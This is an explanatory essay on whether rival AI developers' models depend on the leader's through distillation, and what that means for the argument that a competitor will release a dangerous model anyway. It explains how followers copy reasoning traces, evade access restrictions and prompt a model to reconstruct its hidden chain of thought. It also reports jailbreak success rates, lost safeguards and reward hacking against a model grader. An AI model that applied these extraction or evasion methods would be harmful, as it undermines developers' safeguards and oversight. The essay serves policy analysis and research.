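# When rival AI models derive from the leader's: distillation, imitation and the "someone else will release it" argument

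## What is the argument that a rival will release it anyway?

Companies that build AI models must decide whether each new model is safe enough to release and what restrictions to put on it. One common argument for releasing a model, or for restricting it less, is that a competitor will soon offer a comparable one anyway, so holding back would greatly harm the company and protect almost nobody. The argument depends on whether the competitor's model would arrive just as soon, and be just as capable, if the first company held back, which people who make the argument seldom discuss. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because AI developers can train their models on one another's outputs, read one another's papers and see from one another's products what is achievable.

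The leader is the developer that first reaches or releases a given capability. A follower is a developer that later reaches a comparable capability by any route, and the lag is the time between the two releases.

### A release decision

Suppose the leading company has finished training a model and the biology tests are inconclusive. The model answers many of the questions a would-be weapons maker might ask, but nobody can tell whether it would help a novice make a weapon. If the company classes the model as dangerous, its rules require stronger safeguards (refusals, filters, limits on access), which will take months to build. Its staff believe a follower is about six months behind.

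Parts of this have happened. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, activated a stricter tier of protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months later, despite a randomised controlled trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high either. Karnofsky calls this uncertain position a "grey zone" and expects developers to spend a long time in it. Shanghai AI Laboratory had the same difficulty with biological and chemical risks. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it could not rule out that most of the leading models belonged in its "yellow" zone, where models need closer monitoring and controlled deployment.

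Doubt of this kind allows the consequences of a classification to influence it. Under the rules Anthropic followed until February 2026, the company would have had to pause or slow down on its own if it found that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. In *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, the technology writer Parekh (2026) relays a November 2026 Axios report that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have come to doubt whether there is any safe way to release their strongest in-house models. Axios based its report on more than two dozen sources.

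### The defence in premises

At this point somebody in the meeting mentions the follower. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A follower will soon release a comparable model, with safeguards no stronger than the leader's.
2. From then on, anyone who wants to do harm can use the follower's model, so the harm will occur whether or not the leader has released.
3. Holding back costs the leader a lot, in revenue, in position and in influence over how the technology develops.

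Therefore restraint costs the leader much and prevents little, and the leader may as well release, or classify the model leniently.

The conclusion is "little" rather than "nothing" because restraint still prevents any harm the leader's model would have done during the lag. A defender of the argument can accept this and reply that six months is short.

Some people make the argument about models that are already out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), for instance, treats the added risk of an open model as minimal if the model merely replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. Others make it about models they expect. Several companies' safety frameworks contain one version or the other. The distinction matters because today's decision might change the release date of a model that a follower has yet to finish, but not of one that is already public.

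### Why serious people accept it

Some evidence supports premise 3. According to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that the company had held its Mythos model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The post also cites Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, in which the company warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Anthropic has an interest in making its caution look like a sacrifice, but a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the warning deserves some weight.

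The more public-spirited reason concerns which developers lead the field. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

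Karnofsky also sees no plausible way to secure a model against state-backed thieves within about two years except by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting deployment so severely that the effect is similar. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a leader's pause as an opportunity. And because the evidence of danger would probably still be ambiguous, he thinks outsiders might see a lone pause as a false alarm.

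People outside the company find at least part of this convincing. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they first reacted rather negatively when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. They nevertheless came to agree that the collective action problem is real, because the total risk depends on several developers and none of them can reduce it alone. Even *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a critical brief from the same institute by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), accepts the intuition that a company might ask why it should pay for precautions that do not make the world appreciably safer.

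Anthropic has still held back on occasion. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would postpone the start of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, and Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date. Still, if Anthropic thought the defence settled every case, it would have had no reason to announce a delay without waiting for its rivals.

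### The hidden premise

Premise 1 is a forecast, but the argument needs a stronger claim. "A follower will have this in six months" usually describes a world in which everybody expects the leader to release. If the estimate is based on past lags, it is based only on cases in which the leader did release, because otherwise there would be no lag to measure. A leader deciding whether to hold back needs a different date, the one on which the follower would have a comparable model if the leader released nothing. The defence as stated therefore relies on a hidden premise, that the two dates are the same and the two models are equally capable.

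This premise is easy to find in how people phrase the defence. A footnote in Anthropic's policy describes weighing the company's own systems against "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and "unavoidably" implies that the leader's conduct makes no difference to those systems. AI Impacts, a research group, makes a similar complaint about talk of an AI race, in which people give up on coordination because they presume the other players are "immovably committed to winning". Critics can also leave the premise unchallenged. Williams and colleagues attack premise 2, disputing at length whether total harm would stay the same once a rival's riskier model was out, but they take the rival's model as given.

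How much risk one developer adds depends on whether the others would succeed without it. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the habit of excusing a risk by pointing to other people's risks. One reader replied with an imaginary case of three developers, each "independently" 80% likely to build a system that could kill everyone, and each with only a 10% chance of making it safe. The chance of disaster is 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The arithmetic is right, but the small difference depends on the assumption that the developers are independent. If the other two each had only a 50% chance of succeeding without the third, the third would add about 22 points.

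Two sweet shops near a school illustrate the distinction. The owner of the first is thinking of selling a new, very sour sweet that is bad for children's teeth. She could start on 1 March, and she expects the second shop to sell something similar from 1 May. Her counterfactual impact is the difference between the damage to children's teeth if she sells the sweet and the damage if she does not.

Suppose the second shop has already ordered its own sour sweets for delivery on 1 May. If she holds back, she spares the children only two months of sour sweets, assuming they would not eat more with two shops selling than with one. The second shop's sweet is an independent release, which economists would call exogenous, because its date and content would be the same whatever she did. Now suppose the second owner has no such plan. If she starts selling, he will notice the queue at her door in March,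 buy a bag, work out the recipe and have his own version ready by 1 May. If she holds back, she spares the children those two months and everything that would have followed. His sweet is a dependent release, which economists would call endogenous, because without hers it would have come later, been weaker or not come at all.

A parent watching the street would see the same events in both cases, one shop in March and the other in May. So no one can tell from the lag alone which case they are in.

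The same problem affects marginal risk, the measure that companies more often use. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it, for open models, as the risk that a release adds to the risks from existing alternatives. If the leader counts a follower's expected model among the alternatives, marginal risk equals counterfactual impact only when that model is independent. Otherwise the baseline includes some of the leader's own effects. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) leaves open whether companies should count competitors' expected systems, and warns that if they do, each might behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

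Rivals' dependence on the leader does not necessarily favour restraint, either. If Karnofsky is right that some followers would see a pause as an opportunity, they might speed up when the leader slows down. Holding back would then achieve even less than defenders of release claim.

### How developers make and release a model

What a developer needs to build a model determines whether a follower depends on the leader. A large language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing and computer code, and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The model gains its general abilities at this stage, which UA.News describes as the most expensive and time-consuming. The step Anthropic postponed was the start of pre-training.

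A model fresh from pre-training can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training makes it useful. Typically, the developer trains it to imitate examples of good responses written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make attempts like the better ones more likely. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers use it heavily to improve reasoning, and a model trained this way usually writes out step-by-step working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Models also learn to refuse harmful requests during post-training.

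A developer can release a finished model in two main ways. Through an API, a paid interface, outsiders send requests to a model running on computers the developer controls. They receive text but never the weights, and the developer can filter requests or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model privately and train it further. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that once this has happened, there is no way to withdraw all the copies. A developer can also keep a model for its own staff, one of the options Parekh describes insiders debating.

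### Three channels, and what is not one

A follower can put questions to the leader's model and train its own model on the answers, which researchers call distillation. This gives the follower training examples that it would otherwise have had to produce itself.

A rival can also use the leader's published methods without any access to the model. A paper that explains which training recipe worked lets readers skip some of the failed experiments that came before it.

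The remaining channel is proof of possibility, the knowledge that somebody has achieved a capability. Even if the leader explains nothing, a follower's managers and investors may now fund a goal they had doubted or thought years away.

A company can close some of these channels and leave others open. If it sells access to a model but publishes nothing about its training, it still exposes the model's outputs. A company that announces a result but keeps the model in-house reveals little beyond the fact that the result is possible. "Holding back" can therefore mean several things, each with different effects on followers.

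Models can also resemble one another, and appear within months of one another, without their developers influencing each other. Developers buy similar chips, train on much of the same public text and read the same university research. If a faster generation of chips reaches all of them in one year, several may reach the same capability soon afterwards, with the chips as a common cause. *Marginal risk is BS* argues in a footnote that developers' risks are correlated because they build with similar technology, so if one system turns out to be unsafe, the others probably will too.

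Common causes support the defence, because the chips and the university papers would have reached the follower even if the leader had stayed silent. A method is a common cause if the follower got it from a university laboratory, but a channel of dependence if it came from the leader's own technical report. In the school gate example, both owners might have found the sour sweet in the same wholesaler's catalogue. The second shop's release would then be independent, even though it came later and looked like a copy. Showing dependence requires evidence that something passed from the leader to the follower, and that the follower would have been slower or weaker without it.

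## How does training on another model's outputs pass on its capabilities?

Researchers can study distillation more directly than the other channels by training one copy of a model on a teacher's outputs, training another copy without them, and comparing the two. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and they can see everything the teacher computes. A follower copying a leader's model usually sees only text, so its own model learns less from each example, though recent experiments suggest that it can still learn a great deal.

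### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Before a language model writes a word, it computes a score, called a logit, for every word in its vocabulary. (Strictly, it scores tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, worked on image and speech recognition rather than language models, but the mathematics is the same. They used a softmax with an adjustable "temperature", T:

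qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of word i and qᵢ is its probability. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature softens the probabilities by shifting some from the most likely word to the others.

Suppose a teacher model with a vocabulary of three words and a student model that has learned little so far both have to continue the sentence "The cat slept on the".

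| | sofa | roof | moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's score | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Teacher's probability at T = 1 | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| Teacher's probability at T = 2 | 69.0% | 25.4% | 5.7% |
| Student's score | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Student's probability at T = 2 | 45.2% | 27.4% | 27.4% |

If the student trains on a sentence in which somebody wrote "sofa", the training raises the score of "sofa" and lowers the scores of "roof" and "moon" equally, because both count as wrong. The teacher's probabilities also show that "roof" is a sensible continuation and "moon" is not. Training towards them at T = 2 raises "sofa", lowers "moon" a good deal and leaves "roof" almost unchanged.

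The quantity that training reduces is called the loss. For matching the teacher it is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, where p stands for the teacher's softened probabilities and q for the student's. In the example it is 0.95, and it would fall to 0.77 if the student matched the teacher exactly. Where the correct answers are known, Hinton and colleagues added a second term for getting them right:

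Loss = a · T² · H(p, q) + (1 − a) · H(y, q′)

In this formula, y gives the correct answer a probability of 100%, q′ is the student's probabilities at T = 1, and a sets the balance between the two terms. They generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the correct answers than on the teacher's probabilities. The factor T² compensates for softening, which shrinks the first term's effect on the student's weights by roughly that factor. Later work often writes the first term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, as *Survey on Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) does. The two versions differ only by a quantity that the student cannot change, so training has the same effect.

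Hinton and colleagues trained a big network to read handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, but 74 when it also learned to match the big network's softened probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected the network's learned bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the big network assigned to "3" when shown other digits.

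### When the API returns only text

Yang and colleagues call distillation "white-box" when the developer can see inside the teacher and "black-box" when only its outputs are available. A follower that buys access through an API is normally in the black-box position. If it asks the teacher to continue the sentence about the cat, it gets back one word, probably "sofa", and no sign that "roof" was a reasonable alternative. The loss becomes

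Loss = −Σₜ log q(word t, given the words before it)

This is the loss developers use in pre-training, except that another model wrote the text.

In principle, the follower could estimate the probabilities by sending the same prompt many times. "Sofa" would come back about 88 times in 100 and "roof" about 12, and a student trained on all the replies would learn those proportions. But "moon" would appear only about once in 170 replies, and a real model chooses from many thousands of tokens at every step. So the follower has to pay for many replies to learn what the teacher's owner can read directly. A practical advantage of training on text is that the two models need not share a vocabulary or an internal design.

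### Four uses of a teacher's text

A follower can use the text it buys in at least four ways. An example problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The answer is 47.

The simplest method is to collect the teacher's answers and train the student to reproduce them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The student learns what a good answer looks like, but a final answer such as "47" contains almost no information about how to reach it.

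If the API also returns the chain of thought, the follower can train the student on it. The teacher might count 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, add them to get 53, then check the total and subtract 6 because it counted the six multiples of 15 twice, which gives 47. The student learns to imitate each step, including the check.

The follower can also have the teacher grade the student's own work. Suppose the student answers 53. The follower sends the answer to the teacher with a marking scheme, and the teacher gives it four out of ten because it ignores the overlap. The follower then uses the marks as scores in reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek did something similar with its own models, as it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair of answers four times, and the company kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner to train an automatic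 grader for helpfulness.

Finally, the teacher can write new problems for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program marks the student's attempts, so the training data need not include the teacher's solutions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three rival laboratories of copying Claude, describes all four uses.

Grading and task generation can help a student improve beyond what imitation allows, because they reward it for success rather than for resemblance to the teacher. A student that perfectly imitates a teacher's answers also copies its errors, but one that learns from its own attempts can find a method the teacher would not have used, and training will reinforce that method if it works.

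A teacher that grades still limits the student, but less strictly. It may recognise a good solution that it could not have produced, much as people can follow proofs they would never have found. However, the student may also learn to earn higher grades without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek found that long training against its model-based preference grader could cause reward hacking, and used that grader only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of reinforcement learning.

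A student model can improve the most on problems that a program can check, provided the answer key is right, because the teacher no longer judges the result. But if the student never solves a problem, reinforcement learning has no correct answers to reinforce. Imitation can supply the initial competence, so a follower can first train its model on copied chains of thought and then improve it by reinforcement learning.

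### Early imitation mostly copied style

In the months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, several groups fine-tuned small open-weight models on its replies and reported that the results nearly matched ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitators from models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters.

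They prepared two sets of training data, one broad and one narrow. For the broad set, they gathered tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations and replies from public sources, without using OpenAI's API. For the narrow set, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' replies with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the imitation models' replies as equal or better. But broad imitation lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score on the factual test from 20 to 15, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. Training the same model on the narrow data instead raised its score to 27, closing about two-thirds of the original gap.

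The crowd workers had been responding largely to style. Before imitation training, the model wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and after the most training it did so in 81%. Its tone became almost as authoritative as ChatGPT's, whether or not its facts were right. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge and capability from pre-training, and that modest fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it already has. Starting from a larger model helped far more than adding imitation data.

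On this evidence, distillation posed little threat to a leader unless the follower had an equally good base model or wanted to copy one narrow skill. But Gudibande and colleagues trained only on ChatGPT's replies, and they noted that more advanced ways of collecting data, or using the target model in reinforcement learning, might change their conclusions.

### What reasoning traces changed

Distillation changed when models began to write out long chains of thought, also called reasoning traces. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained largely by reinforcement learning, along with several smaller models distilled from it. DeepSeek made the smaller models by fine-tuning existing open-weight models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. It used no reinforcement learning on these smaller models.

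*DeepSeek-R1* reports a comparison that can be used to measure how much a teacher model helps. DeepSeek trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, coding and science problems, while the other trained only on samples from the teacher, R1.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 |
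|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test than the one trained by large-scale reinforcement learning, even though its training took less computing power. DeepSeek concluded that a small model trained this way needs enormous computing power and may still not match a distilled one. It added that advancing beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. R1 itself scored 79.8% on AIME, higher than any of the models distilled from it.

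DeepSeek owned the teacher model in this experiment, so it could generate as many traces as it wanted. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, were closer to a follower's position because they obtained their traces from Google through an API. They collected 59,029 questions and had a Gemini reasoning model answer them all. They discarded badly formatted examples and questions their own models could already solve, then chose 1,000 of the rest from across 50 subject areas. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

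The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers stopped the model from finishing and added the word "Wait" so that it kept working. The Gemini teacher scored 60.0%. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) later questioned how much adding "Wait" contributes to the way s1's scores rise with longer reasoning, and traced most of that pattern to cutting the reasoning short. This criticism does not apply to the initial rise to 50.0%.

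In *s1*, only 53.6% of the 1,000 teacher solutions were correct, so the student cannot have been learning mainly from the right answers. Training on all 59,029 examples gave a score of 53.3%, not reliably better than training on the selected 1,000, while training on 1,000 chosen at random gave only 36.7%. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pre-training had already exposed the model to a lot of reasoning and that the traces merely activated the ability. If so, the leader's outputs give a follower with a strong base model a quick way to bring out an ability the model nearly had already. The follower might have found another way, later or at greater cost.

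These scores should be read with some caution. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 26.7% to 50.0% is seven more correct answers. On the 2025 exam, the first s1 model scored 26.7%, though a version retrained on R1's traces for the same training questions scored 50.0%. Muennighoff and colleagues also list DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model at 72.6% on AIME 2024 in one table and at 58.3% in a later one. The figure of a thousand examples is also slightly misleading, because a follower using this method would have to buy all 59,029 traces before choosing among them.

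Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, trained a base model on fewer than 920 distilled examples. The distilled model reasoned better than both the original and versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. It more often tried several approaches to a problem and commented on its own progress, and Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement to this flexibility.

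In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers analysed a simplified reasoning task on which some fine-tuned models need exponentially more computation to reach an answer. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by teaching the model to backtrack from dead ends. The researchers proved that a student model fine-tuned on the reasoning traces of such a model becomes similarly efficient, because the traces include the backtracking.

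Commercial models can also serve as teachers. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the student scored 0.76% before fine-tuning, 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone, and between 51.75% and 54.78% after training on the traces. The initial score below 1% suggests that part of the gain came from learning the expected answer format. The traces helped much less on harder competition problems, where the student scored between 12.09% and 16.33%, compared with 11.25% after training on questions and answers alone.

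### What copying leaves out

A weak base model limits how much a student can learn from any teacher. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME by 28.9% to 9.3%, but lost to it on PhD-level science (33.8% to 49.9%) and on one of two programming tests. The larger Qwen students outscored the smallest on all of these tests. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) reports one group of researchers' finding that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer do not consistently benefit from long chains of thought and do better with shorter ones. So a follower still has to pay for pre-training or find a good open-weight model to start from.

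A second difficulty is that the student is trained on text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue from text it wrote itself. If it writes that 33 plus 20 is 63, it must continue from a mistake that the teacher would hardly ever make and that the training data may never show how to fix. Training on the teacher's chains of thought helps because they contain some corrections, but only of the teacher's own errors. If the teacher grades the student's attempts instead, the feedback addresses the mistakes the student makes.

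A more capable model can also be a worse teacher if its way of reasoning doesn't suit the student. *Hint Tuning* (2026) found that training a model on reasoning traces it had written itself worked markedly better than training it on traces from the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The paper attributes this to differences in notation, abstraction and step size, which force the student to change its style and improve its reasoning at the same time. However, some of the models in the study had already been trained on R1's outputs and may have had little left to learn from it. Muennighoff and colleagues also got worse results from Claude 3.7's traces than from R1's, although they did not publish the scores.

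A leader can also hide its model's chain of thought or show customers only a summary, which deprives followers of some of the most useful training material. *Compress-Distill* (2026) compared students trained on full reasoning traces, shortened traces and answers alone. Shortening the traces to between 12% and 30% of their length made the students less accurate at every size tested, and students trained on answers alone did worst. In *The Distillation Game*, summaries also helped the student, but less than full traces did.

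If the teacher model's chain of thought is hidden, a follower can try to get the model to reconstruct it. Anthropic reports prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The reconstruction may differ from the hidden original, but it may still be good enough to learn from. A follower can also use the teacher to grade answers and generate tasks without access to its chain of thought.

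### Why safeguards need not carry over

The defence of release assumes that a follower's safeguards will be no stronger than the leader's, and distillation gives some reason to expect them to be weaker. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It offers no measurements and has a commercial interest in the claim, but there are plausible mechanisms by which distillation could lose them.

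Some safeguards, such as filters that screen requests, limits on who may have an account and staff who investigate misuse, are part of the company's service rather than the model, so training on the model's replies cannot reproduce them. DeepSeek's tests of R1 suggest how much such measures can matter. R1 gave unsafe responses to 25.2% of test questions by itself and 8.5% with the company's external risk controls. When the testers added jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to defeat a model's safety training, the figures were 85.9% and 4.3%. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the controls. The tests did not cover models trained on R1's outputs.

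Other safeguards are in the weights, chiefly a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. A student can learn to refuse by imitation, but only from examples of refusal. A follower that collects thousands of maths and coding solutions will have few such examples, and one that collects more widely can delete them. To make its model refuse harmful requests, the follower would then have to do its own safety training, which costs money and isn't needed for the copied capabilities to work.

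Safe behaviour can nevertheless be copied. As Gudibande and colleagues trained their imitation models on more of ChatGPT's conversations, the models' replies became less toxic. The broad set of ordinary conversations they used included refusals, so the models learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT did. A follower that wanted a safe model could therefore get some help from imitating a careful leader, but avoiding toxic language is a much easier test than refusing to help a determined weapons maker.

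It is less clear whether dangerous capabilities pass to the student. The experiments with reasoning traces mostly tested maths, science questions and programming. If the leader's model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, a follower has no explanation to copy, and Gudibande and colleagues' results suggest that broad imitation transfers factual knowledge poorly. But the student may already have some knowledge of pathogens from pre-training. If it learns from the leader's model to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes, it may be able to apply those skills to questions that the leader's model would have refused.

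## Have rivals trained on the leaders' outputs?

Some rivals have said they did. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had partly used OpenAI's technology to train its models, and several groups of Chinese researchers describe similar work in published papers. For the strongest Chinese models, though, the evidence is mostly accusations by American companies and officials, who have published few of the records behind them.

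An accusation of distillation usually combines three claims that need different proof. The first is that the follower sent large numbers of requests to the leader's model. The leader can check this in its own logs, although it may have to infer who was behind an account. The second is that the follower used the answers as training data. Companies also query rivals' models for other reasons, such as comparing them with their own or having them write software, so the best proof of training comes from the follower's documents, staff or computers. The third is that this training made the follower's model more capable. To prove that, somebody would have to compare the model with one built without the copied answers, as DeepSeek did with its two copies of Qwen.

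The "someone else will release it" defence is weakened only if training on the leader's outputs improved the follower's model. If it didn't, the follower's release did not depend on the leader, however often the follower queried the leader's model.

### Accusations and an admission, February to June 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo about distillation to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to Semafor, the company described how it looks for users who score its models' responses, try to extract the models' reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. These signs are evidence of querying and of what the user probably intended, but they don't show what happened to the answers afterwards. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distillation.

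Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of having had a combined total of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says all three evaded its restrictions.

Anthropic's evidence that rivals queried Claude is fairly specific. It says that data attached to the requests led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Its evidence that the rivals trained on Claude's answers is less direct. It rests largely on the pattern of the requests, which were highly repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable skills, such as coding and using software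 tools. A company comparing Claude with its own model would also send repetitive requests, but it would be unlikely to need 13 million of them.

Anthropic asserted that the Chinese companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", but it gave no measurement. It also used the claim to argue for chip export controls, which hold back its competitors.

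In its February account, Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. It also says that when it released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

If the account is accurate, it is direct evidence that a follower reacts to a leader's release, and it supports the view that such a release changes what goes into the follower's next model. MiniMax did not choose when Anthropic released the new Claude, and it is hard to think of another reason for MiniMax's engineers to change course that day. The switch does not show how much MiniMax's model gained from the new Claude, or whether it came out any sooner. If Anthropic had held the new Claude back, MiniMax would presumably have kept querying the old one and released its own model anyway.

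In a White House memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, also accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports that Kratsios accepted that the copiers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models. But he claimed that their products can appear comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reports. If he is right, a follower's benchmark scores may overstate how much it has copied.

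The best evidence of training in these months came from an American company, xAI. On 30 April, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's lawyers asked about xAI, he admitted it had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. TechRound, citing the New York Times and Reuters, reports that he said xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its own models, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. The admission embarrassed him in a case he had brought, so it deserves more weight than an accusation against a competitor. It leaves open which xAI models he meant and how much they gained.

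Copying also runs from China to the United States. Gordon (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. Later in July 2026, the Chinese government made its own accusation, reported under the headline *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Even a company that sells its own models to the public may therefore lead some rivals and follow others.

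In late June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of the "largest known distillation attack" on Anthropic's models, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. SCSP, an American think tank, wants stronger protection for American models, but its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* cautions that such counts are allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified.

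### Larger counts in September

By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies and gave these counts for the period since February.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
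| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – | – |

There is no count for the seventh company, SenseTime, because it bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. So a follower can train on a leader's outputs without querying the leader's model. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges probably include many of the 28.8 million that Anthropic had already reported, since the two periods overlap.

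These counts include all queries, but only some of them produced new training material. Anthropic says that over one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but its models learned nothing from any reply it did not save. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected.

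Anthropic's claims about training are firmer for some companies than for others. It states that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data and used it in Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but says only that Zhipu "likely" used Claude's outputs throughout its training. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and then launch and monitor training runs. In a case like that, Anthropic's logs may contain direct evidence of the training, so Anthropic would not have to infer it from the questions Claude was asked.

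The September account also describes Alibaba using Claude to build reinforcement learning environments and advance its research on model design, neither of which is distillation. A follower that uses the leader's model this way may finish its own model sooner even if it never trains on the output.

### The September advisory

The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

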